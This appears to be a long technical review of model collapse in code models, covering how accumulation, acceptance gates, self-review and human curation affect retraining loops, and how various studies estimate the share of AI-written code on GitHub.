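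Accumulation means that old data stay in the pool. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error then stays bounded under certain conditions, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that for two standard test cases, linear regression and fitting a bell curve, collapse happens with probability one unless the data grow fast enough or remain available.

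Dohmatob and colleagues raise the objection known as "strong model collapse". As Shi and colleagues summarise it, performance degrades even when synthetic data are only a small fraction of the training set. The formula for the pool gives a simple version of this. With s = 0.01 and a constant δ of two points, the pool settles about 0.02 points away from the human data, and adding more data at the same mix does not remove the gap. The gap is tiny, but it would eventually limit a laboratory that expects errors to keep falling as its datasets grow.

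Replacement and accumulation differ in whether they assume that human data remain in the training set. The objection to accumulation, however, rests largely on a stricter standard than bounded error, which means that models don't get worse without limit. A laboratory may want its models to improve as much as they would on the same amount of human data.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference for a learner that estimates an average from a growing pool of data. A share α of each new batch comes from the learner's own previous estimate, which it can't distinguish from human data. With human data only, the expected squared error falls as 1/t after t rounds. It falls at the same rate, up to a constant, as long as α is at most one half. Above one half, it falls as 1/t^(2(1−α)). At α = 0.9, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds instead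 of twice as many. If no human data arrive after the first round, the error levels off at about 1.64 times its initial value.

Both sides are therefore correct at α = 0.9. Accumulation works in the sense that the error goes to zero, but the models collapse in the sense that their error grows without limit relative to what human data would have achieved. The threshold is one half because the pool contains two kinds of error. New sampling noise averages out as 1/t, but errors inherited from earlier models fade more slowly as α rises, and they dominate when α is above one half.

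Rare cases can be worse. Amin and colleagues consider an input so rare that the first training set may not contain it. If the first model guesses its label wrongly, later models add more wrong labels, people add correct ones, and ordinary training follows the majority. At α = 0.9, the wrong labels become the majority and remain so forever with a probability of 0.8. Code models could likewise keep misusing a rarely used function of an obscure library, though the effect on average error would be small.

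Other training methods can avoid this problem. Amin and colleagues proved that a learner can keep reducing its error at any α below 1 by using the labels that differ from the previous model's answers, since a person must have supplied them. Their method doesn't account for how much computation it needs, and it relies on a single model that always gives the same answer to the same input. On GitHub, however, a function that differs from one assistant's output may come from a person, another assistant, or a second sample from the same assistant.

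Most of this theory measures averages, which may miss other kinds of damage. Shi and colleagues note that the loss of variance in the theory is often too slow to matter in practice, but in their experiments with image generators, quality and variety fell quickly. A generator that started from 32,768 real photographs produced new images at first, but within several rounds of replacement it only copied its training images. They report the same shift under accumulation. Nobody has shown that code models behave this way, but the result is a reason to measure copying as well as average loss.

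### Networks of models

In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent models that learn from one another as a network. An arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's output. A stable source is either human data or a model that never changes. They use the stricter definition of collapse, in which error grows without limit relative to training on the same amount of human data.

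They proved that a model collapses exactly when some of its training data comes, directly or through other models, from a model that gets no data from a stable source, even indirectly. If three models train only on one another's output, all three collapse. So does a fourth that adds some of their output to its human data, even if most of its training set is human data. But a model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if all of that data traces back to stable sources.

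One extra arrow can change the outcome for the whole network. In another example, a fixed model is the stable source for several others. If it starts to train on the output of one of them, it stops being a stable source, and every model that learns from it collapses, including one that also has its own human data.

Laboratories that train on fresh crawls of GitHub all receive human code, so the theorem gives no reason to expect collapse among them. The risk would come from models trained in a closed loop on synthetic data, if their output then entered the public corpus. Wu and colleagues prove their results for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a wider class of statistical models. They assume that every arrow supplies at least a fixed fraction of the receiver's data in every round, so the theorem does not cover a network in which the human share falls towards zero.

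### How well the assumptions fit public code

Public code involves both replacement and accumulation. In a crawl without file histories, such as The Stack v3, rewritten files replace their earlier versions, while untouched files accumulate. Laboratories also train on a limited number of tokens. If they sample these evenly from a growing pool, the share of early human code in each training set falls even if none of it is deleted.

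The δ/(1−s) bound assumes a constant number of human examples per round, but human contributions may shrink. Hardt gives an exact condition for this case, based on each round's new human data as a fraction of the whole pool. If the sum of these fractions grows without limit over time, the corpus converges to the human distribution; otherwise, part of the initial gap remains forever.

A constant human contribution each round eventually closes the initial gap if model output is also constant, but not if model output grows exponentially. Suppose a pool of 1,000 units doubles every round and people always add 100 of the new units. Those 100 units make up 0.05 of the pool after the first round, then 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. These fractions add up to only 0.1, so about 90 per cent of the initial gap never closes.

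This gap can also be between old and new human habits. When Python programmers abandoned *urllib2*, the human distribution changed, but the old files stayed in the corpus. If people wrote all the new code, 10 per cent of the gap would remain after the corpus grew tenfold. If models that exactly reproduce the pool wrote 90 per cent of the new code, 79 per cent of the gap would remain. Accumulation protects the corpus against sudden drift, but it also preserves obsolete code, and models that repeat this code make it last longer.

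The model share s may also rise every year, which would keep raising the long-run limit δ/(1−s). Accumulation still restricts how fast the corpus can follow. In the model above, the corpus moves by at most δ times the natural logarithm of its growth factor, or about 0.69δ per doubling, whatever path s takes. This bound does not hold for a laboratory that discards old data.

Taori and Hashimoto expect the calibration error δ to stay level or fall as datasets grow, which is plausible for a model trained only to match its data. This may not hold for coding assistants, because fine-tuning skews them toward some answers, and more pretraining data wouldn't necessarily remove that skew. The bound also requires a fixed mix of inputs. That was reasonable for a photo-tagging model, which hardly affects what people photograph, but a coding assistant can change which programs people write. Finally, these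 models of feedback assume that all output enters the pool, whereas developers reject or correct some of it, as the next section describes.

The bound's weakest assumption is probably that human examples are draws from the original distribution, which stops being true once people imitate models. Suppose a fraction i of human code copies the models' habits. This code counts as model output for the measured feature, so the effective model share becomes s + (1−s)i. At s = 0.5 and i = 0.2, it is 0.6, and the long-run multiple of δ rises from 2 to 2.5. At s = 0.9, the same amount of imitation raises the multiple from 10 to 12.5. If everyone imitated the models, nothing would keep the corpus near the original distribution, even if people still typed half of it.

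Lee and Zrnic's stability condition depends on the same distinction. It loosens as the share of data outside the models' influence grows, and for a series of rounds their guarantee uses the lowest such share in any round. Human-typed code belongs to that share only if models have not shaped it, so even an accurate estimate of s gives only an upper limit on the part of new code that can steady the loop. Nobody has measured how far imitation reduces that part below s.

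## How tests, review and selection change the loop

Not all model output enters the corpus. Developers can compile a program, run it, test it or ask a colleague to review it before they keep it, and laboratories can apply similar checks before they train on it. The effect of each check, or acceptance gate, on the loop depends on which errors it detects and whether its rule changes when the model does.

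### How a gate reweights model output

Song and colleagues describe every gate with one formula. Let p(c|x) be the probability that a model writes program c for task x, and let r(x,c) be the probability that the gate accepts this program. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

q(c|x) = p(c|x) r(x,c) / Z(x)

Accepted output follows the distribution q(c|x) = p(c|x)r(x,c)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the fraction of the model's output for the task that passes the gate. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next model trains on q instead of p.

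An external gate, such as a compiler or a fixed test suite, applies a rule r that does not depend on the model. In an example with invented numbers, 40 per cent of a model's programs work, and a test suite accepts all of these and a tenth of the broken ones. It accepts 46 per cent of the output, and 87 per cent of the accepted programs work. If the next model reproduces this mix exactly and its output goes through the same tests, the share of accepted programs that work rises to 98.5 per cent, because each round of testing multiplies the ratio of working to broken programs by ten.

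A compiler detects fewer errors than a test suite. Suppose that 40 per cent of programs work, 30 per cent compile but give wrong answers, and 30 per cent do not compile. Keeping only the programs that compile removes the last group and raises the working share to 57 per cent, but further rounds do not raise it again. If training turns a tenth of the working programs into wrong ones that still compile each round, the working share falls from 57 to 34 per cent after five rounds, even though every program still compiles. Under the same training error, the test suite above would hold the working share at 89 per cent.

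The *fetch_stock* function from the first section would pass a compiler gate, since importing a module that no longer exists is valid Python syntax.

Because r multiplies p, no gate can restore a program that the model has stopped writing. Only a developer who edits the output or writes new code can do that. An external gate can also move the corpus away from what people would write. For example, a style checker that rejects single quotation marks is independent of the model, but it can increase the calibration error δ of accepted code on that feature. In a gated loop, the relevant δ is that of the code that passes the gate.

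### When a model judges its own output

A self-gate takes r from the model itself, so its rule can change with every round of retraining. Song and colleagues proved that such a gate has no effect once it gives the same acceptance probability to everything the model is likely to write for a task. If r(x,c) equals a constant k for all these programs, Z(x) also equals k and the two cancel, so q equals p. This holds for any nonzero k, so a reviewer that rejects nine out of ten programs regardless of quality has the same effect on the next model as one that approves them all.

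An external gate such as a compiler also stops filtering once all of a model's output passes. But it will reject programs again if later models make more syntax errors, whereas if a model filters its own output, retraining may shift its standard along with its errors. Song and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models give higher scores to text in their own style, so a model whose output becomes narrower may also start to score that narrower output higher.

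Review by a model can still be useful if it stays close to an external standard. Let ε be the largest gap between the model reviewer's and the external rule's probabilities of accepting the same program, and let z be the smallest fraction of output that the external rule accepts for any task. Song and colleagues proved that the two resulting distributions of accepted programs differ by at most 2ε/z, measured as the sum of the probability gaps over all programs, which can never exceed 2. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.2 when the external rule accepts half of the output but 1 when it accepts a tenth, so the guarantee is weakest for a model that writes mostly bad code.

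Many gates on GitHub fall between external gates and self-gates. Copilot has done 60 million code reviews, according to a GitHub post cited by Song and colleagues. If one company's model reviews code from another company's model, this is not strictly a self-gate, but both models may have learned the same mistakes from the same public code. Similarly, when a coding agent writes both a function and its tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can appear in both, and the function will pass.

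### Five rounds of retraining with different gates

Song and colleagues compared gates by repeatedly fine-tuning four open code models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, StarCoder2-3B and Code Llama-7B. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and 3,000 steps of training on those programs produced the next model. The main runs added no new human code.

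One version had no gate, and two had external gates. The compile gate accepted any program that passed Python's built-in *compile* function, and the quality gate required at least 50 tokens and limited repetition. With either gate, the model kept writing programs until 5,000 had passed.

The other two versions used self-gates, which kept the quarter of 20,000 programs that the model itself scored best. One kept the programs with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The other, the label gate, kept the programs for which the model gave the word "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

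The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that the models solved on the first attempt, both before the first round and after the fifth. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python problems with tests. For each model, the table includes the external gate and the self-gate with the highest final score on HumanEval+.

| Model and benchmark | Start | No gate | External gate | Self-gate |
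|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 (compile) | 10.4 (label) |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 (compile) | 5.8 (label) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 (compile) | 12.2 (label) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 (compile) | 7.1 (label) |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 (quality) | 12.2 (label) |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 (quality) | 6.6 (label) |
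| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 (compile) | 13.4 (perplexity) |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 (compile) | 17.5 (perplexity) |

Every model ended far below its starting point, whatever the gate. On HumanEval+, a self-gate finished highest for three of the four models, which is in tension with the paper's conclusion that stable retraining requires external verification. The MBPP+ results don't clearly support it either, since StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best there with no gate. For StarCoder2, training without a gate beat both external gates on both benchmarks.

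The self-gates in the experiment also differ from the one in the theorem. They always kept only the top quarter, so they could not approve everything, and their rankings may have retained some useful information even as the models got worse.

The compile gate had a clearer effect on the training data. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, it raised the share of accepted programs counted as running from 33.4 to 89.8 per cent, while the self-gate left it at 32.0 per cent. Many of those programs probably did not run cleanly. In a separate analysis of 500 samples, Song and colleagues reported a pass rate of 89.4 per cent after ten rounds with the compile gate, but only 11.4 per cent of the programs ran cleanly. Another 78.0 per cent stopped because an import failed and still counted as passes, as the *fetch_stock* function would have.

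By the fifth round, the compile gate rejected only about one program in ten. The models had learned to write code that compiles, but they solved far fewer problems. This matches the invented example above, in which wrong answers accumulate because the compiler cannot detect them.

The ranking of the gates is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the difference between 9.8 and 12.2 per cent is about four problems. Song and colleagues also tested a gate that randomly reversed some of its decisions. On the original HumanEval benchmark, the final model kept 23 per cent of its starting score with an accurate gate, 4 per cent with 5 per cent of decisions reversed, and 26 per cent with 20 per cent reversed. More mistakes should not help, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

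The timing of the losses also casts doubt on whether feedback between rounds is the main cause. If it were, the losses should have kept growing. With the compile gate, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 37.2 to 12.2 per cent on HumanEval+ in the first round, and then moved between 7.3 and 13.4 per cent. Much of the damage may instead come from intensive fine-tuning on a few thousand of the model's own programs, which would do harm even if done only once.

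In another test, Song and colleagues added 250 fresh, verified examples to each round, about 5 per cent of the training set. The final model kept 18 per cent of its starting score, compared with 25 per cent for the same filter without the fresh examples and 36 per cent with no filter. This is again a single run, but in theory there is little reason to expect much from so small an addition. If 5 per cent of the data is human, the δ/(1−s) bound in the previous section still allows an error of 20 times δ.

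### Ten generations without a gate

In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common pitfalls in security research on language models, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a longer loop with no filter on the generated code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct on 50,000 Python samples, used it to generate 50,000 new ones, and trained the next model only on those. They repeated this for ten generations.

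They then used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's output. Both the average and the spread rose over the generations, so the programs became less like the material the first model had learned from. The researchers interpret this as degradation and a sign that errors accumulate. But they did not test whether the programs worked, and code can have high perplexity under one model and still be correct.

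Judging by the dataset's name, *self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k*, a model probably wrote the starting data too, and the samples had passed an execution filter. If so, the experiment shows what happens when a laboratory applies such a filter only once.

These two experiments fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on thousands or tens of thousands of programs, whereas a commercial laboratory also pretrains on trillions of tokens, which include a great deal of human code and many new kinds of task. Neither study's main runs used a gate that checked answers. The results show that a closed loop can damage a small code model quickly, but they can't be used to estimate how fast public code would damage a large one.

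### Verified synthetic data and execution feedback

Laboratories that check generated material more strictly have reported large improvements. *rStar-Coder* (2025) trained models on verified competitive programming problems, most of them synthetic. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3 to 62.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 40.1 per cent. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the Qwen model, which also had 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 23.8 per cent to almost zero on the same benchmark.

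Across ten problem collections, about 373,000 of 1.55 million synthesised problems (24 per cent) passed verification. The rate varied from 7 per cent for problems based on LeetCode to 33 per cent for those based on AtCoder, both programming practice sites. A gate can therefore change which tasks a training set covers as well as the quality of the solutions, because tasks that rarely pass end up as a smaller share of the set. The formula above doesn't capture this, since it treats each task separately and keeps the mix of tasks fixed.

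Training on execution feedback makes fuller use of the results than filtering does. In a typical setup, a model attempts a problem several times and a program runs the attempts. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A filter only discards the failures, so the next model learns nothing from them.

Song and colleagues list several systems of this kind among related work. The best known is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which learned from rewards assigned by fixed rules and reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They also describe *phi-1*, which scored 50.6 per cent on HumanEval after training on synthetic data from GPT-3.5, and note that this training was a single round, not a loop.

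These successes are consistent with the experiments above. Tests can detect wrong answers that a compiler accepts, and new problems give the model something to learn besides its own habits. A single round of training on a stronger model's output also brings in that model's knowledge, while a model that trains on its own programs gains only what the gate adds. The improvements show what a loop can achieve when a laboratory controls the tasks and the tests.

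A contest problem has a precise specification and a correct output for each input, but most public repositories have neither, and many have no tests. A check that works well for synthetic problems is therefore hard to apply to a crawl of GitHub, so dataset builders use simpler filters there.

### Gates with a mistaken or narrow standard

An external gate can also be inaccurate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a verifier with imperfect knowledge filters each round's output. In the paper's mathematical model, the learner estimates a set of coefficients θ* from data. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic example if the example's value is close enough to θ_c's prediction.

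At first, the filter can help even if θ_c is somewhat wrong. A model trained on little data has large random errors, and the filter removes many examples that contain them. This reduces the variance of the next estimate but pulls it towards θ_c. The reduction in variance outweighs the added bias when the first model is poor and the verifier is nearly right.

In the long run, the estimate converges to θ_c. The verifier's strictness affects the speed of convergence but not the end point, so making a mistaken verifier stricter does not improve the final model. Unless θ_c equals θ*, the early improvement levels off and may reverse. For code, this suggests that a model trained on programs that pass a test suite with a wrong expected answer will eventually learn that answer, however many programs the suite rejects.

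Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in an experiment with handwritten digits. An image generator started from 500 real images and trained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. Its digits were then visually comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded severely and lost variety. The researchers also tested the theory on a small language model that summarised news, but not on code.

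A gate can also remove variety even when each accepted example is of high quality. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, using models that fit a bell curve to an accumulating pool of data. By their formula, without selection, a pool that gains 200 samples per round keeps about 99 per cent of its original variance on average.

If each round instead keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the pool's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero. The original data remain in the pool but make up a shrinking share of it. The decline follows a power law, so it is fast at first and then slows. Qiao and colleagues focus mainly on hospitals and banks whose own data cover only part of the population, but the same effect could appear if a laboratory ranked generated programs by their similarity to a few admired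 repositories.

A pass/fail test is less likely than a ranking to reduce variety. If the test always accepts two correct solutions, r is 1 for both and the formula leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, whereas a ranking favours one of them in every round. This difference matters for a corpus that needs many styles and approaches.

### Selection by human preference

Developers also choose between programs that work. They accept one suggestion and dismiss another, or keep the version they find easiest to read. Researchers who study retraining call this kind of selection "curation". In a common model of curation, users see several outputs and choose each one with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, a number that measures how much they like it. If the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, users in this model choose the one with the higher reward 73 per cent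 of the time.

Repeated selection can turn a modest preference for one style into nearly uniform output. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, a style with a reward advantage of 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 in every round. Such a style would grow from 10 to 94 per cent of the output in five rounds. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single model in such a loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward. Curation can therefore steer a loop towards what people want, though they may want short, familiar code more than secure code. Yi and colleagues note that curation also destroys diversity.

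The outcome is less predictable when several models share data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's output. They derived a formula for how a small increase in curated data changes a model's long-run reward. The formula combines the direct effect of users' choices with an adjustment for the other model's response, which can outweigh the direct effect.

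When users choose more readable code, an assistant's later code can still become less readable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Users of one assistant choose shorter programs, which raises readability by 1 unit but removes 2 units of comments. A second assistant trains on this code, and its programs become 0.9 units less readable for each unit of comments lost. The first assistant then trains on those programs, and its code becomes 1.8 units less readable, for a net change of −0.8.

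Zhang and colleagues give a similar numerical example, but it doesn't meet their condition for convergence. On each pass through the two models, one combination of features reverses sign and grows by a factor of about 1.6. Retraining would therefore move the models away from the stable point the example describes.

Their experiment with image generators provides better evidence. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half curated, and the researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model. This brought the model closer to its users' taste when at most 30 per cent of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting with a larger fraction, the same addition moved it further away.

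Code assistants could interact in this way through public code. Data scientists may choose brief scripts while library maintainers choose thorough error checks, and each group's assistant may then learn from the other group's choices. Nobody has measured this effect in code.

These models of curation assume that users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* instead models preferences that drift towards the average output of the latest model. If training uses only outputs that users selected, an option that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences eventually takes over completely. A different starting point can produce a different winner, so an option's success is not evidence that people would have preferred it from the beginning.

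In the paper's main experiment, an image generator at first produced ten kinds of object in roughly equal numbers, and the simulated users slightly or strongly preferred one kind from the start. When they preferred airplanes, more than 95 per cent of the images showed airplanes after 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats came to dominate. But preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, and they already favoured the object that came to dominate. Fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of repeated selection than for the effect of changing tastes.

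Real data can prevent this outcome. When 90 per cent of each training set consisted of real images spread evenly over the ten classes, the output stayed close to even, whichever preference the users started with. The paper also proves that there is a single long-run outcome if the synthetic share is small enough, but the proof requires a share below one sixth even if users choose almost at random. With the strong preferences in the experiment, the share would have to be below about one part in ten billion. The experiment was stable at 10 per cent, so the true limit must be far higher, but the theory doesn't determine it.

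The choice of real data also matters. When evenly spread real images made up half of each training set, the share of frogs fell from 10 to 6.7 per cent. The researchers then cut the real images to a third of the set but chose them to protect frogs and three other classes, and all four classes stayed above 8 per cent. A laboratory could similarly add human code in rare languages or styles to its training set.

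## How much new public code models write

The previous sections took the model share s as given, but nobody has measured it directly for public code. Estimates for 2026 range from about 7 per cent to more than 40 per cent. Much of this variation comes from researchers counting different things, such as functions, commits, pull requests or whole projects, and looking for different signs of a model's work.

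### Classifiers that judge the code itself

A content classifier estimates from the code alone whether a model wrote it. Daniotti and colleagues (2026, *Science*) trained one on Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. Most of their human examples date from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the machine-written examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Because the two versions do the same job, the classifier has to rely on how the code is written rather than what it does. When tested on pairs of unseen functions, one machine-written and one human, it rated the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written 96 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.96).

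By this estimate, models wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions that US developers published at the end of 2024. The figure was 23 to 24 per cent in Germany and France, 20 per cent in India, and lower still in Russia and China. Newcomers to GitHub used models for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced developers.

The article's data end in December 2024, before most of today's coding agents came out, although it appeared in January 2026 and its abstract uses the word "currently". An earlier version, *Who is using AI to code?*, used 80 million commits by 200,000 developers and gave a US share of 30.1 per cent, so accounts of the work differ slightly. That version put the US share at zero in 2020, as a sound method should, and the shares at the end of 2024 at 15.4 per cent in Russia and 11.7 per cent in China.

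False alarms can distort such estimates. If a classifier catches a fraction t of machine-written functions and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, it flags

ts + f(1−s)

of all functions. Suppose that t is 0.9 and f is 0.05. At a true share of 30 per cent, the classifier flags 30.5 per cent, because the misses and false alarms almost cancel. At a true share of 2 per cent, it flags 6.7 per cent, more than three times too many. Researchers can correct for this if they know t and f, but both can change with the language, the type of project and the model that wrote the code.

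In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DetectCodeGPT, a detector of machine-written code, on yearly snapshots of eight well-known repositories. The detector inserts random spaces and line breaks into a piece of code and measures how much this lowers the code's probability under a language model. A large drop counts as a sign of machine authorship.

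In October 2021, the same year GitHub launched Copilot, the detector flagged 82 per cent of the code in Go-github, a library that Google maintains. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 70 per cent. It also fell from 57 to 38 per cent in Guava and from 41 to 26 per cent in Kafka, but rose from 11 to 22 per cent in Act. Ji and colleagues suggest that the early figures reflect false alarms, repetitive or template-based code, later changes to the repositories, and the resemblance between human test code and model output, rather than real use. Go-github fits this explanation, since tests made up 62 per cent of a sample of its flagged code and nearly all flagged files shared passages with other files in the project.

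The study uses the 2021 figures as a baseline and examines the changes since then, but this doesn't make the method reliable for Go-github. If the false-alarm rate was about 82 per cent and stayed there, adding machine-written code could lower the flagged share only if the detector flagged less than 82 per cent of that code. The detector would then be more likely to flag a person's code than a model's. If the false-alarm rate changed instead, we can learn little about models from the trend.

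The classifier of Daniotti and colleagues is better supported, because they trained it for one language and tested it on labelled examples. They also found that it worked on code from newer models, though somewhat less accurately until they retrained it. It could still overcount if developers adopt a model's style in code they write themselves. The 29 per cent figure covers only open-source Python from the country with the highest share of the six.

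### Traces in comments and commits

Other researchers look for explicit signs that a developer used a model, such as the comments that the *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* collected. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used similar comments to find 42,792 functions and other pieces of code, and 9,843 whole files, that models probably wrote. Researchers can't use such collections to estimate s, because most developers leave no such comment.

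Coding agents leave more regular traces than editor suggestions do. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for them in World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories. They distinguish four kinds of trace:

- The agent commits under an account of its own.
- The commit message contains a signature, such as a line that names the agent as co-author.
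- The developer's name carries a suffix, such as "(aider)" for the tool Aider.
- The project contains a configuration file for the agent, but its commits show almost no sign of it.

The number of commits found can depend heavily on which trace a study searches for. All methods together found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code in the October 2025 snapshot, but searching for its bot account alone found 28,154 of them (3.3 per cent). Claude Code usually works under the developer's own name and adds a signature to the commit message, so a count based only on bot accounts would have been too low by a factor of 30.

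Khosravani and Mockus describe the larger number as a lower bound, though it probably includes some false matches. When they checked samples by hand, every bot-account match was correct, but only 75 per cent of the message-signature matches in the October 2025 data were. That sample covered several agents, and the rate for the April 2026 snapshot was 90.5 per cent. Missed commits probably affect the number more than the false matches do, because developers can switch the signature off.

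Searching pull requests finds a different mix of agents than searching commits. AIDev, a separate dataset, has 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code and 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. Maintainers often "squash" a pull request, merging all its commits into one, and the agent's name disappears from the history. Of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev has Codex pull requests, the commit search found Codex in only 37. The pull request search missed 79 per cent of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code.

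In the census, agents made 1.6 per cent of commits in December 2025 and 6.7 per cent in March 2026, not counting ordinary bots, across 315,426 projects with at least one visible agent commit. Visible agent commits must be a smaller share of all public commits, because these figures exclude projects that have none. But the true model share could be far higher than 6.7 per cent, because the method misses unsigned agent work and nearly all editor suggestions. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, yet Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5 per cent of commits.

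### Adoption by whole projects

Counting projects avoids part of this problem, since one trace is enough to identify a user. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, examined 128,018 active GitHub projects in February 2026. Each had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They reached their estimate in three steps:

1. Agent configuration files, or instructions to keep such files out of the repository, appeared in 15,467 projects.
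2. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but did have agent commits or pull requests. Together the two groups make up 22.2 per cent of the sample.
3. Only 61 per cent of the projects in the first group also had visible agent commits. If the same is true of projects without configuration files, the 12,951 are 61 per cent of a group of about 21,220. This raises the total to 28.7 per cent.

The third step is a rough extrapolation, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows whether developers who hide their configuration files also hide their commits more often. The same team has repeated the estimate several times. The table's October figure comes from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and its April figures come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

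| Date of estimate | Projects | Share with agent use |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Main sample | 15–19% |
| February 2026 | Main sample | 22.2–28.7% |
| April 2026 | Main sample | 26.5–32.9% |
| April 2026 | Created after August 2025 | 71.8–76.2% |
| End of May 2026 | Main sample | 31.6–38.2% |

A project counts as a user even if an agent wrote only one of its thousands of commits. In February, the median project with visible agent commits had agent help in 6.7 per cent of its commits since adoption. In the April data, the median was close to 30 per cent for new projects and 10 per cent for older ones. A quarter of the new projects had agent help in about 75 per cent or more of their commits.

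The new projects in the sample may not be typical. To be included, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months, which is easier with an agent. Many were also tools for building or running agents, and their developers have an obvious reason to use agents.

Commit sizes suggest that even these figures are too low. The median commit classified as human added 10 lines in older projects but 29 in new ones, which is closer to the 42 lines of the median agent-assisted commit. Robbes and colleagues consider such a jump implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of the commits without signing them. They haven't tested this, and new projects might have larger commits anyway because developers are adding whole files.

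### Surveys and company figures

Surveys can cover private use that leaves no trace, but they usually measure whether people use a tool, not how much of their code it writes. Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2023 GitHub survey in which 92 per cent of 500 US developers used AI coding tools. Ji and colleagues cite Google's 2025 DORA survey, in which 90 per cent of nearly 5,000 professionals used AI at work. Neither figure estimates s. If 90 per cent of developers let a model write a tenth of their code, and all developers wrote the same amount, the model share would be 9 per cent.

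People may also answer inaccurately. Daniotti and colleagues note that employees may hide their use of these tools to avoid judgement, while those at a company that promotes the tools could have a reason to exaggerate it.

Companies can measure this more directly because they can log accepted suggestions. Meta reported that its assistant CodeCompose generated 8 per cent of the code written across the company, according to Robbes and colleagues. Google reported 25 per cent of new code in 2024, and Microsoft reported 20 to 30 per cent in 2025. Daniotti and colleagues take the Google and Microsoft figures as support for their method because they are close to the classifier's result for US Python. The agreement is only suggestive, since the companies counted different code and may have defined "generated" differently.

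### Growth in commits and pull requests

Total activity on GitHub has grown so fast that estimates from a year ago are out of date. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of one or more commits). In August 2026, GitHub announced that monthly commits had doubled in four months (Campbell 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). The traffic exceeded GitHub's capacity and caused an outage. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits a month, a sixfold increase in one year.

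EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17 per cent in March 2026 to more than 40 per cent in September. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, also gives the 40 per cent figure. The September total was 110 million, about six times as many as in March.

By a rough estimate, pull requests without an agent's first draft also seem to have increased. In March, agents started about 18 million of roughly 108 million pull requests, which leaves 90 million. In September, the total was at most 275 million, which leaves up to 165 million after subtracting those that agents started. Some of the remainder may contain agent work that GitHub did not recognise, but there is no sign in these figures that people are contributing less code in absolute terms.

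The sixfold growth in commits gives a rough upper estimate of agents' share. If the number of human commits had stayed the same and agents had made all the additional ones, agents would now make at least five sixths (83 per cent) of all commits. If human commits had doubled, this would fall to 67 per cent. Ordinary bots could also account for part of the growth. GitHub hosts private repositories too, so its totals may not describe public code.

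### Why the shares differ

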